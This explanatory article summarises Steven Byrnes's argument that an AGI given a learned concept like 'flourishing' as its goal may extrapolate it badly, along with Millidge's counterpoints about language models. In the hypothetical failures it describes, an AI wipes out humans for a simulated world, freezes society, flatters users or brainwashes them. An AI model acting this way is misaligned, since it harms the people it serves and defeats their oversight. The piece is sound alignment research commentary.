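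The value function has worked as intended, so raising the valence won't help. At a valence of 100, the scores would be 20 and 60. The game example comes from Byrnes. An endless modified version of *The Sims* is a poor match for flourishing, but he suggests that an AI might wipe out humans in favour of it if everything it could feasibly do with real people matched even less well. Or it might stop human society from ever changing, because change would make the match worse.

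One precaution is to have the AI reject any plan that doesn't match the concept well. With a threshold of 0.8, it would reject both plans and do nothing. Byrnes considers this kind of paralysis a fairly safe failure, but he expects developers to lower the threshold until the AI does something useful. In this example, lowering it to 0.5 would make things worse, because the AI would accept the counterfeit plan and still reject the genuine one.

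Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that simple software could detect when an AI's concepts are breaking down. Deciding what to do next is harder. The software could pause the AI and print its activations for people to judge, but he doubts people could interpret them quickly enough. An AI with the goal of consulting people could explain the case itself, but its concept of consulting people would also have to work in unfamiliar situations. For example, the AI would have to know what to do if its supervisor were drunk, and recognize when it had asked a leading question.

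A language model has some advantage here because it can usually describe an odd case in words its supervisor knows. A brain-like AI that had learned to speak could also do this, unless the case depended on concepts it had no words for.

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by finding goals precise enough to apply in any future. Byrnes doesn't dismiss this, but he knows of no concept that would stay precise in every world the AI could create, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect society from other dangerous AIs.

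### Why Byrnes has become more pessimistic

In 2023, Byrnes was unsure whether his plan would lead to a good future. By January 2025, he said only that such ideas were not completely certain to cause human extinction. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he is "much more pessimistic" about this approach than about designing a reward function inspired by human social instincts.

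A powerful AI would create unfamiliar cases for itself by inventing things and rethinking its ideas. Experiments would correct its false predictions along the way, because their results don't depend on what the AI expects. But nothing comparable would correct a mistake about what counts as flourishing.

Byrnes illustrates this with a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago to pass on their genes. She gives them sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar, and tests them in the Africa of the time. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and birth control. The drives she gave them still work, but new options have led people to behave in ways she never expected.

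The story is better evidence that such surprises happen than that the 2023 plan would fail, since Ev gave people drives and never tried to make a learned concept their permanent goal. Byrnes acknowledges the difference but isn't reassured, because it means his plan has no historical precedent. In *My AGI safety research*, he says he finds it unnerving that the AI's motivations would be so unlike those of any agent that has ever existed.

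Byrnes also thinks people overestimate how well a concept like flourishing extends to new cases. Many words largely express approval or disapproval. A cook "seasons" a dish with salt, but someone who dislikes nutmeg may say the cook "contaminated" it with nutmeg. Byrnes puts "flourishing" in the same category. People apply it by consulting their own feelings, so the concept always seems to give them the right answer, whereas an AI would have only the bundle of associations.

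This is a good reason to distrust the intuition that "flourishing" is a clear enough target, but it doesn't show how badly an AI would extrapolate the concept. Some researchers expect subtle philosophical mistakes, or a future that is good but not as good as it could have been. Byrnes expects blatant failures, partly because he thinks common-sense ideas of the good rest on confused concepts that won't survive a better understanding of the world. He admits he has no crisp argument for this.

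By 2026 he had also become more specific about which goals he could install. He thinks they would have to be simple concepts, concrete things, matters with immediate feedback, or something connected with people's feelings. He doesn't know how to install a complicated goal such as "what an idealized version of us would want". The simple goals also have problems. An AI that wanted people to be pleased with its answers would try to please them instead of being right, and one that wanted them to be pleased in the long term might try to brainwash them.

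### Whether current models already extrapolate well

A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* objected that Byrnes underestimates how well current models generalise human moral judgment to new situations. Millidge agrees that they do this well. He points out that Claude can reason in detail about fairly unusual cases using moral intuitions it picked up somewhere in training, and he doesn't see why a future AI couldn't do the same.

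Millidge has also argued that alignment should generalise further than ability, because knowing what people want is usually easier than knowing how to achieve it. Byrnes says, for example, that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is certainly against making one. An AI that had learned such preferences from people could apply them to plans that no person could have come up with.

Byrnes replies that the strange cases people can put to a language model aren't really new to it. The internet is full of science fiction and readers' reactions to it, so the model has already seen people's opinions about uploaded minds and artificial worlds. For a truly unfamiliar case, he suggests imagining how today's world would look to an ancient Egyptian.

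If he is right about the training text, learning from it has another advantage. A model that has read thousands of stories about the future has a concept of flourishing that covers many more cases than anyone could film. A brain-like AI could read the same stories, but without the human drive to absorb culture, it might not learn to judge them the way human readers do.

His reply is hard to test, because any case anyone can describe may resemble something in the training text. Researchers could ask models about technologies that appeared after their training ended, and compare the models' answers with people's answers after living with those technologies. But this would be a weak test, because it would cover only a few years of change, far less than the change between ancient Egypt and today.

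Millidge doubts that humans would pass the Egyptian test either, since modern people fall far short of ancient Egyptian standards for worshipping Ra. The Egyptians might approve of modern morality after enough reflection, but Millidge notes that modern people would naturally think so. The only general solution he can suggest is to freeze both a system's values and the concepts they depend on. A released language model's weights are already frozen in this way until the next version, but Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI has to keep learning how the world works to do anything important.
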